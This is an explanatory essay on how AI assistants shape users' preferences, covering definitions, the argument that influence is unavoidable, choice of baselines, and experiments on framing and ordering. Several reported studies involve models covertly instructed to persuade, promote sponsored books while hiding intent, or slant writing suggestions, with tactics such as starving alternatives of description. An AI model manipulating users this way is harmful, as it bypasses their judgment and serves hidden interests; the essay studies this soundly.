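# Why capable AI assistants unavoidably shape the preferences they serve

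## What preferences are and what counts as influencing them

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Most current assistants are built on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. People ask assistants what to cook and what a contract means, and also which job to take or whether to leave a partner. The answers have some effect on what people later want, and some researchers think no design could remove it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) calls keeping AI systems from influencing human preferences an implausible goal and argues for governing the influence instead. Developers commonly train assistants to satisfy human preferences, so an assistant that changes those preferences also changes the standard by which people judge it. The strength of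 the claim that influence is unavoidable depends on what "preference" and "influence" mean, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists use these words in different ways.

### Choices, statements and reflection

A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), such a ranking concerns value rather than fact and always belongs to somebody. It is also comparative, whereas terms like "good" and "desired" apply to one item at a time. Someone can like both tea and coffee and still prefer tea.

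Nobody can observe a preference ranking directly, so economists usually infer it from choices and speak of "revealed preferences". A man who buys crisps at the station every evening, when fruit is on the same counter, reveals a preference for crisps. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states altogether. Few economists followed him that far, and there are good reasons to be cautious about inferring preferences from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw only the first choice would conclude that she prefers having no fruit to having an apple. Choices also depend on which options are available, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge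 of meta-preferences* (2022) raises this limit for software that learns from clicks.

An alternative is to ask people what they prefer. If asked, the man with the crisps may well say he prefers fruit, which is then his stated preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, list the usual problems with asking: people do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can change the answer.

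After thinking the matter over, the same man might conclude that he would rather not crave crisps at all. That is a reflective preference, one he holds after thinking about what he wants. Many reflective preferences are about other preferences, such as a smoker's preference not to prefer smoking. Franklin and colleagues call these meta-preferences. The difference between momentary and reflective preferences matters in practice for assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts what users want in the moment, such as more engagement, with what they say they want after reflecting, such as a more fulfilling life.

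Reflective preferences are the hardest kind to define. Many writers take them to be what a person would want with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions already expresses a meta-preference, since some people feel that their real wants show in emotional moments rather than calm ones. Kanwal and Tran instead ask whether the person, looking back from the end of their life, would endorse the path it took. This test is weak on its own, because an assistant may have helped to form the preferences the person judges with, but Kanwal and Tran pair it with other constraints.

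Preferences also differ in what they rest on. Someone may prefer fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents tooth decay. This preference is derived, and she would probably lose it if she stopped believing that. Her preference for mint over aniseed may be basic, meaning that it rests on nothing further and she prefers mint for itself. (Philosophers often call derived preferences "extrinsic" and basic ones "intrinsic".) On a view that goes back to David Hume, facts can show that a derived preference is mistaken, but not that a basic one is.

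### Three cities

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant which of three cities she should move to. The capital has the best-paid jobs in her field, the coastal city has low rents, and her sister lives in the inland city. The table scores each city out of ten on each consideration, based on what Ruth believes about the city, and weights each consideration by how much it matters to her. A city's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of that consideration, so the capital gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.9.

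| City | Pay (weight 0.5) | Affordable rent (0.3) | Closeness to her sister (0.2) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Inland city | 5 | 4 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Coastal city | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5.3 |

Few people do such calculations, and the numbers are invented. The arithmetic is useful because it separates four things that an answer can change.

The simplest way for the assistant to change Ruth's ranking is to change her beliefs, which leaves what she cares about the same. If it correctly reports that inland employers pay better than she thought, the inland city's score for pay rises from 5 to 6, and the city moves to the top with 6.2.

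An answer can also affect which options she notices. Suppose it mentions a university town she had never considered, an hour from her sister, with scores of 6, 6 and 7. The town's total is 6.2, higher than that of any of the three cities, whose order stays the same.

An answer can also change how much weight Ruth gives each consideration. One that opens with her sister and dwells on the years they have lived apart might move a tenth of the total weight from pay to family. The inland city would then lead the capital by 6.2 to 5.4, though Ruth has learned nothing new about either. In decisions about jobs and homes, it is often doubtful that the weights existed beforehand. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them". Whether people have settled preferences for an assistant to discover is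 a separate question.

Finally, an answer can change what Ruth wants for its own sake. Over several conversations about mornings by the water, she may begin to want to live by the sea, and not as a means to health or cheap rent. If we add the missing column for this to the table and it gives the coastal city one point, that city wins with 6.3.

Whether these four cases count as preference changes depends on the definition. On a narrow definition, a preference changes only when a basic preference does, meaning something a person wants for its own sake. Ruth's new love of the sea counts, but her corrected belief about pay and the university town case do not. Wide definitions include all four cases. Franklin and colleagues define preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable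 Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is about as wide as possible, with a single "cognitive state" that covers everything affecting how a person evaluates what an AI does, including beliefs and emotions.

The shift in weights is hard to classify under the narrow definition because an observer can't tell that day whether a basic preference has changed. One has changed if Ruth now cares more about her sister, relative to money, than she did last week. But she may only have been thinking of her sister because the answer began with her, in which case Ruth's basic preferences are the same and the effect may be gone by morning.

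The wide definition is more useful for judging assistants, because Ruth will sign a lease based on a derived preference as readily as on a basic one. Derived preferences can also become basic ones over time. Franklin and colleagues propose a causal framework in which preferences and behaviour shape each other, alongside a person's capabilities and the setting in which they choose. Behaviour often comes first. Ruth might move to the coast purely for the rent and find two years later that she would not live away from the sea, however low the rent. An answer that at first changed only her belief about rents would then have led, through her own behaviour, to a change in a basic preference.

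### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

An assistant influences Ruth's preferences if they develop differently with it than they would have under a stated baseline, such as no assistant, a search engine, or a human adviser. A baseline is needed because people change their minds anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the software that picks which items a user sees in a feed. One of its baselines is how a user's preferences would drift if the feed were random, which it calls natural preference shifts. Which baseline is right for an assistant is disputed. Whichever is chosen, an assistant that recommends the inland city has not influenced Ruth's ranking if she would have arrived at the same ranking under that baseline, even though she followed its advice. An assistant can also influence her unintentionally,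 for example through a list that happens to put the capital first.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. A rational persuader is open about the aim, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these hold up to the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which is deliberately planting a false belief, is a form of manipulation. The paper treats coercion, which forcibly removes options, and nudging, which rearranges the setting of a choice, separately.

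An assistant that openly argues for the inland city using accurate pay figures is persuading Ruth. If it tells her, with no grounds, that going elsewhere will break her sister's heart, it is manipulating her.

Sources define manipulation differently. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a part of persuasion, whereas *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping and places more emphasis on manipulation being covert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also makes the target's lack of full awareness central, and adds that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate, which raises the question of whether language models deliberate at all. It is simpler to define manipulation by how it works, as influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgment, regardless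 of intent.

Manipulation is therefore much narrower than influence, and a measure of one is a poor guide to the other. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to argue for one side. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers counted the manipulative tactics in the model's messages, and separately measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed compared with those of the card readers. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it influenced people. A model can thus use many manipulative tactics with little effect, and a large change in someone's views does not prove that they were manipulated.

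An influence can fall short of manipulation and still be unacceptable. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. They draw these distinctions using what they call preference-change preferences, which are a person's preferences about how their preferences come about. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera by going to performances but appalled to acquire it through subliminal messages.

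Franklin and colleagues draw their criteria from existing work on behaviour change. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative when it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to unconscious influence because people cannot then understand why they have the resulting preference. The economist Richard Thaler warns against "sludge", design that serves the designer's interests at the expense of the person choosing. Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to want influences that are free of manipulation, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals.

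The correct figure for inland pay meets all the criteria. The conversations about the sea are much harder to classify. They may have been honest, and Ruth may be happier on the coast, but they gave her a new goal, while the criteria require help with the goals she already had. An openly labelled advertisement for flats in the capital is difficult for a different reason, since it manipulates nobody but still serves the advertiser first. Franklin and colleagues offer no test that would settle such cases. Their distinction does establish that whether an influence is manipulative and whether it is permissible are separate questions, and much of what assistants do to preferences is probably neither manipulative nor clearly permissible.

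### How assistants learn what people want

Value learning means training an AI system to infer what people want and to act on it. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers which goals would make a person's behaviour sensible, assuming the person is rational or nearly so. For chat assistants, developers rely heavily on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer uses many such judgments to train a reward model, a learned function that scores an answer by predicting how much people will prefer it, and then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each comparison records a choice made on the spot, often by a hired rater rather than the eventual user, so the scores may miss what either of them would want on reflection. As Carroll and colleagues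 point out, current methods also represent human preferences with a single fixed reward function, which doesn't account for the possibility that a user would judge the same two answers differently after a month of talking to the assistant.

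## The argument that influence cannot be avoided

A developer who worries about such changes might try to build an assistant that leaves people's preferences alone. Kanwal and Tran, who call that goal implausible, reason that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral", since any design makes some actions easier and others harder. Carroll and colleagues argue that most AI systems deployed among people will affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. For an assistant that answers questions, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

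1. Every answer is finite, so it includes some things, omits others and puts what it includes in some order.
2. What an answer includes, omits and puts first affects what users believe, which options they notice and what they choose.
3. People's choices and experiences affect what they later prefer.
4. Refusing to answer, or answering at random, also affects what users believe, notice and choose.
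5. Therefore no way of responding leaves users' preferences untouched.

### The cafeteria and the premises

An older version of this argument concerns employers and governments. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put the healthiest food first, or the most fattening, or pick an order at random, or try to give people what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler argue that if the order has a large effect on what people take, there may be no fact about what they would choose on their own. She still has to put the food in some order.

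The evidence offered for this argument comes mostly from default rules, which settle what happens to people who do nothing. When employers enrolled staff in a retirement savings plan automatically and let them opt out, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. New Jersey's default car insurance policy was cheaper but came with no right to sue, and about 20% of drivers paid extra for the full right. Pennsylvania's default policy included the full right, and 75% of drivers kept it rather than give it up for a lower premium. Assistants probably don't have effects this large, because a default applies automatically, while users still have to act on an assistant's advice.

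Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Three cities can be listed in six orders, and an assistant that discusses all three has to use one of them. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and experiments on framing and order support it.

A sceptic might object to premise 2 that the user sets the question and the answer only follows her lead. This is partly right. If Ruth asks for the average rent of a one-bedroom flat in the coastal city, honest answers will differ very little, but if she asks where she should live, the assistant has to decide almost everything about the reply. Earlier answers can also prompt later questions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point by analogy with social media, where people choose content partly because of what they have already seen. Ruth might ask about ferry timetables only because last week's conversation was about the sea. A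 new user's first question has no earlier answers behind it, but it is usually open enough that the assistant still has to decide much of the reply.

For premise 3, Kanwal and Tran review research in which people who had chosen between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, so it is more likely to apply to Ruth's choice of city than to her taste for mint toothpaste. There is also some evidence from conversations with AI in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which found that talking to an AI shifted people's later preferences about whom to discuss personal issues with, even if they had not chosen the AI. Emotionally engaging behaviour in the conversations predicted these later preferences after the researchers controlled for initial preferences, but this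 correlation doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the shift.

Premise 4 is the weakest. Sunstein and Thaler consider an employer who sets no default and makes every employee choose. Even this policy affected enrolment, which was higher than under an opt-in rule but lower than under automatic enrolment. An assistant that declines to discuss cities, however, may change nothing compared with having no assistant, because Ruth keeps the beliefs she had, including her mistaken figure for inland pay, or asks someone else. So the argument is much stronger when applied to assistants that answer than to one that refuses everything, which nobody would use.

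An assistant that answers at random can still influence what people choose. Suppose Ruth adds 0.3 to the total of whichever city is listed first. Before she asks, her totals are 5.9 for the capital, 5.7 for the inland city and 5.3 for the coastal city. If the assistant shuffles the list, the inland city comes first a third of the time and wins by 6.0 to 5.9. The capital wins otherwise, because the coastal city reaches only 5.6 even with the bonus. Ruth would certainly have chosen the capital, but now has a one in three chance of choosing the inland city. Among 3,000 people with the same totals, about 1,000 would switch from the capital to the inland city. The shuffle helps whichever city is a close second, even though every city is equally likely to be listed first.

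Some things are also hard to randomise. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, give the example of a doctor who knows that the way she describes a treatment will affect the patient's decision. Once the patient has asked for her help, it is hard to imagine what randomising her description would involve.

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion is slightly too strong. The premises show that different answers tend to have different effects, so most answers, though not necessarily all, will leave people with different preferences than they would otherwise have had. Whether some answer could leave Ruth's preferences exactly as they would otherwise have been depends on what "otherwise" means.

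### Choosing a baseline

Carroll and colleagues give the most precise definition of influence. They describe a person at each moment by a cognitive state θ, and a path ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}) records how that state develops over H steps. Chance plays a part, so each policy π, meaning a rule for what the AI does in each situation, produces a probability distribution over paths. They then suppose that there is an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. A policy influences the person if

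P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

that is, if the distribution of paths with the AI differs in any way from the distribution when the AI does nothing.

This definition is useful for proving theorems, but it makes the claim that an assistant has some influence nearly trivial. If the assistant changes Ruth's chance of settling on the capital from 70% to 69.9%, it has influenced her. The cognitive state also includes beliefs, so a user who learns one new fact from an answer will usually count as influenced, even if her ranking of the cities stays the same. The claim would be far from trivial if the definition covered only basic preferences, such as Ruth's new wish to live by the sea, or if it set a minimum size for the influence.

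Sceptics can fairly say, then, that an assistant influences people only in the sense that everything does, including the weather on the day Ruth visits the coast. Ivanković and Moles say much the same about cafeterias. They write that it is true "but trivially so" that surroundings influence choices, and that the critics of Sunstein and Thaler never denied it. The definition leaves out what matters about an assistant, which is how large its effects are, whether they lean one way, and whether anyone could have predicted and changed them. An assistant differs from the weather in these respects.

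It is also hard to say what "doing nothing" means. Researchers who try to limit the side effects of AI systems have faced the same question, mostly for simulated agents. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) uses as its baseline a world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. *Low impact agency* (2023) also considers a system that is on but whose output we would regard as doing nothing, such as an empty string.

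For a warehouse robot, doing nothing may be nearly the same as not being there, but the two are very different for an assistant that someone has consulted. If Ruth had no assistant, she might have phoned her sister. If she asks the assistant and gets an empty reply, she may think that it has broken or that her question was improper. Silence can also do harm when someone needs an answer urgently, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that inaction is not always safe.

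*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes another option, the stepwise baseline, in which the system acts as usual until its last action and then does nothing instead. Applied to an assistant, this would compare each message with silence at that point in the conversation. But by the fiftieth message about mornings by the water, the first forty-nine have already changed Ruth, and the baseline includes those changes. Each message could therefore seem nearly harmless even though together they gave her a new goal.

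Deference can also replace inaction as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always delegates to the human. A chat assistant could always delegate by handing every question back, but being asked "What matters most to you?" may well affect what Ruth later wants.

Experimenters often use a simpler baseline, the person's own starting point. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised advice, recommends measuring influence directly, for example through changes from an initial judgment. This is practical, but without a comparison group it also counts changes of mind that would have happened anyway.

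Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they treat this as a reason for more caution. It may be better to compare an assistant with a realistic alternative instead of with inaction. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth the correct figure for inland pay and nothing else, and the inland city now leads the capital by 6.2 to 5.9. The table compares this with what might have happened if she had used no assistant, a search engine that turned up the same figure, or a human adviser who gave her the figure and then talked at length about her sister, which moved a tenth of the total weight from pay to family.

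| Baseline | Inland city's lead over the capital under the baseline | Its lead with the assistant | Influence of the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.5 towards the inland city |
| Search engine | +0.3 | +0.3 | None |
| Human adviser | +1.2 | +0.3 | 0.9 towards the capital |

Depending on the comparison, the same true sentence pushes Ruth towards the inland city, has no effect, or pushes her towards the capital. None of these results is wrong. Comparing the assistant with no assistant measures the whole effect of consulting one, but this is unrealistic if Ruth would certainly have looked elsewhere. A search engine is a better comparison for studying what changes when people switch to assistants, and a human adviser is better for judging whether an assistant behaves as a good adviser would.

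The search engine case is also a counterexample to the conclusion as stated above, because the answer leaves Ruth's preferences as they would have been anyway. An assistant could achieve this generally by reproducing whatever the search engine would have shown, but it would then pass on the search engine's influence, and people would have little reason to use the assistant.

### Some users, every user, or a lean across users

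"Assistants influence preferences" can mean at least three things, each needing different evidence. For each user i, let dᵢ be the change in the inland city's lead over the capital, relative to the chosen baseline. Ruth's dᵢ is 0.5 if the baseline is no assistant. The weakest claim is that dᵢ differs from zero for at least one user. A stronger claim is that dᵢ differs from zero for every user. The claim with the largest social consequences is that the average dᵢ across users differs from zero, meaning that the assistant moves people towards one city on the whole.

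A single experiment can establish the weakest claim for a particular assistant if it assigns people at random to different answers and finds a difference. The *Annie* experiment does this, but only for choices. Participants' decisions changed when the agent drew on context about them, although it gave them no new evidence. No experiment can test every possible design, so we need the numbered argument to extend the claim to all of them.

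The usual experiments can't show that every user is influenced, because they measure averages, and an average can shift even if most people are unaffected. Some people have firm preferences, and others think carefully enough to resist. Ivanković and Moles cite the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell, who argued that asking people to give reasons for their choices can reduce framing effects. In reply, Ivanković and Moles give the example of a school student who reads posters warning him about the cafeteria's layout, heeds them for a while, and then gets busy with his exams. Attention is limited, so nobody can scrutinise every setting in which they choose.

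The argument seems right, but it supports a claim about people over time rather than about each answer. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of shifting a person's preferences, about 95% of people would experience at least one shift within 300 answers. It is therefore plausible that nearly every regular user is influenced at some point, but not that every answer influences its reader in a way that matters.

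People who have already made up their minds are the hardest case for the claim that assistants influence every user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that even when someone only asks an assistant to carry out a decision, the response can still determine whether the action happens and what form it takes. Ruth might ask for an email accepting a job and get a draft that asks for another week to think. The draft would influence what she does, but it would influence her preferences only if the extra week changed her mind.

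Effects on individuals may also average out to zero. An assistant might lead Ruth to choose the inland city over the capital, and a man called Tom to do the opposite. Both would have been influenced, perhaps a great deal, even though the number of people choosing each city stayed the same. An assistant can also shift users' choices in one direction overall without changing every user's choice.

One reason to expect a lean is that the same model answers a very large number of people, so it repeats any habit it has with many of them. Using different models might not avoid this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average, although one would hope that answers vary more between models than within one. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*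 (2026) objects that similarity means little without a comparison, and that the original study collected no human answers. If human advisers would give equally similar advice, the models' similarity is no reason to expect a lean relative to human advice.

Studies of what models recommend provide more direct evidence. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) found that models recommending venues overlook some neighbourhoods more than others. In a simulation that assumed 10% of dining decisions follow the models' advice, visits and revenue shifted from some types of food and brands to others.

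In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a case close to Ruth's. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models, to advise a person choosing between three cities and to score each city out of ten. The scores varied markedly with the language of the question. Across the study's tasks, which also covered universities and travel, the models tended to favour places where people speak that language. These leanings might partly cancel out across the world, but they would not do so among people who ask in the same language.

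Neither study measured whether anyone's preferences changed. They show that recommendations lean, and premises 2 and 3 make it likely that some users follow them. To show that an assistant moves a population's preferences in one direction, and by how much, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the assistant or a realistic alternative and compare the average change in preferences. Akbulut and colleagues told the model which side to argue for in their experiments, so their results can't show which way an assistant leans without such instructions.

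### From unavoidable to permissible

Sunstein and Thaler argued that some arrangement is inevitable, and concluded that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided", where paternalism means trying to steer people towards what will make them better off. They called their opponents' position "a literal nonstarter". Most of their critics accept the claim about influence but reject the conclusion about paternalism.

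Kelly argues in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice* that defenders of libertarian paternalism fail to separate the claim that some influence is inevitable from the claim that the right response is paternalistic. He imagines a cafeteria director deciding whether to feature sea bass, which is better for her customers' health, or an egg sandwich, which is better for the environment. She may learn from research on framing that customers will tend to take whatever she features, but not whether to put their health or the environment first.

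Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, notes that people who object to nudging mostly object to designers who intend to change behaviour, and that designers can avoid intending this. For example, a city can design a park purely for beauty and cost, even if the result happens to encourage football. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, reports that critics also complain that intentional shaping replaces the chooser's judgment with the designer's. But Grill thinks no artificial setting for a choice is morally neutral, so if changing one costs nothing, keeping it as it is needs a justification too.

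Ivanković and Moles defend a narrower version of the inevitability argument. Their cafeteria manager, Carolyn, can predict fairly well what customers as a group will take under every available arrangement, including the one she inherited. Whatever she does, she picks an outcome, so customers can't reasonably complain merely that she considered the effects when arranging the food, though they can still complain about which arrangement she picked. Naïve Bill, a novice who understands the effects of only one arrangement, has no such defence, because he could have chosen not to use it. A developer that has tested how several styles of answer change what users choose is in a position like Carolyn's if it also knows the effects of the style it already uses.

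Even if an assistant can't avoid all influence, it may be able to avoid a particular influence. When it lists cities, one of them must come first, but it doesn't have to be the capital. Suppose a property company pays the assistant's developer to put the capital first, and the developer defends itself by saying that any order would have influenced the user. This is true but irrelevant, because the developer could have used an order that nobody had paid for. A particular effect is avoidable if the assistant could have given another acceptable answer that didn't have it.

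Sometimes there is no such answer. If Ruth has the wrong figure for inland pay, correcting it will change her ranking, and keeping quiet will leave her with a ranking that rests on a mistake. The developer can't then be at fault simply for affecting her choice, but it still needs a reason to prefer one effect to the other. Here it has a good reason to correct her, since she asked for help and the corrected figure is true.

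The argument also assumes that the assistant exists and that people consult it. Carroll and colleagues observe that in some settings an AI can take no action that every possible future version of the user would prefer to inaction. They suggest that developers in those settings should ask whether to build the system at all.

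## How choosing, framing and ordering what an answer says steers the user

Two answers to Ruth's question can both be accurate and still steer her to different cities. Suppose one reads:

> The capital pays best in your field, and nine in ten people who move there for work are still there a year later. The coastal city is cheap, and the inland city is near your sister. The next step is to look at flats in the capital.

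Another reads:

> In the inland city you would be near your sister. The capital pays more, but its rents are the highest of the three, and one in ten people who move there for work leave within a year. The coastal city is the cheapest. The next step is to look at jobs in the inland city.

Call them the capital answer and the inland answer. They differ in selection, framing, order and the default they set.

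Selection means deciding which facts to include in an answer. It works through attention, since people tend to weigh the facts in front of them and may not notice what is missing. The capital answer leaves out the capital's rents. If Ruth then ignores rent, the capital's lead over the inland city grows from 0.2 to 0.8 on her original scores.

"Nine in ten stay" and "one in ten leave" give the same figure. Choosing between them is framing, which means presenting the same facts so that some aspects stand out more. The inland answer draws attention to a loss, and people generally respond more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) covers three kinds of framing. Risky-choice framing presents the same odds as gains or as losses. Attribute framing describes one feature in a good or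 a bad light, as "nine in ten stay" does. Goal framing stresses either the benefit of acting or the cost of not acting.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasons why order matters. People rely too heavily on the first information they receive (anchoring), and they remember it better than what comes later (primacy). If Ruth reads about the capital's salaries first, inland pay may look poor by comparison, but if she reads about her sister first, the same pay may seem acceptable in return for living nearby.

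The next step offered in each of Ruth's answers is a default, though a much weaker one than automatic enrolment in a savings plan. Departing from a default takes effort, and people also tend to favour whatever is already in place. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) recounts experiments in which Samuelson and Zeckhauser found this status quo bias among 486 students making decisions about budgets, investments and job offers.

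Status quo bias also appears when a chatbot presents the options. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), describing one way of splitting a budget as the status quo raised the share of people who chose it from 14% to 51%, about the same effect as in earlier studies. Describing a job offer from one college that way raised its share from 53% to 70%, a weaker effect than in the original experiment. A third scenario showed no effect.

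### How much order matters compared with wording

Xu and colleagues tested emphasis and position separately. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. For each topic, the page had the same twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

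Compared with people who saw no summary, people who saw one moved towards its side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.4 of a point on a six-point scale. The summaries drew only on results already on the page, so extra facts can't explain the shift. Some of the material was false, but the comparison group saw the same claims. Repetition might explain part of the shift, since people who saw a summary of the benefits saw those claims twice.

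Position mattered less. A summary at the top moved attitudes more than one in the middle, but the difference was clear only for summaries of harms (about 0.17 of a standard deviation). Position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Including a summary did affect both, but when benefits and harms were tested separately, only the harm summaries had a clear effect. Participants looked at a static page once and answered questions immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show how long these effects last.

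The gap between the effects of order and wording is much wider in a shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had different instructions.

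After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and reconsider that decision after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

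| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
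| Chat, model told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Users picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. Listing sponsored books first in a chat raised this to 26.8%, which is reliably above chance but not reliably above the figure for search. Telling the model to persuade users added another 34 percentage points, so wording affected choices here far more than order alone did.

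The models' wording favoured sponsored books partly by neglecting the others. Models told to persuade wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one. They added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, giving no reason to be interested. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model did more of this. Praise showed no such link, but almost every conversation contained praise, so a link would have been hard to detect. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't control which tactics a model used. In Ruth's case, an equivalent answer would give the capital a warm paragraph and the inland city half a sentence.

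The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a ten-point drop, so it doesn't show that labels have no effect. But more than half of the people shown the labels still chose a sponsored book. Instructing the model to hide its intent made it harder to detect but also less persuasive, apparently because it toned down the tactics that worked.

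Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book rather than take the dollar, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models had produced genuine conviction. This seems too strong, because around two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. That suggests many of them did not much mind which book they got, and such people are easy to steer. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, or about one in seven of those who had kept it. The rest still kept their book, so the steering had either given them a preference they were content with or led them to a book they would have liked anyway.

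The experiment shows how much a company could achieve through wording if it tried. The 61.2% figure doesn't estimate what an ordinary assistant does to its users, because the researchers told the models to persuade. Without that instruction, the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same way.

Wording can also shift people's preferences when the facts stay the same. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate budget information, but one framed it with values that favour lower spending, one with values that favour higher spending, and one neutrally. On average, people's preferred budgets moved in the direction of the framing. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring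 cuts, and more than half of the liberals who talked to the one favouring increases, resisted the framing and reinforced their original positions. A frame that appeals to one person can therefore push another the opposite way. These proportions are rough, because the study was small and covered a single topic, and 178 of the 514 people recruited did not complete it.

### Suggestions while writing

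AI assistants can also steer people who haven't asked for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had a writing assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden instructions made it argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted views in the other direction, and both shifts were about 0.2 of a standard deviation.

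Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. Few noticed a slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant's side and 30% of those who probably disagreed.

The model had also been instructed to persuade. Under the first version of its hidden instructions, it followed anyone who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a reminder just before the participant's last sentence. Without such instructions, a writing assistant might well have echoed its users more than it opposed them, which raises different problems.

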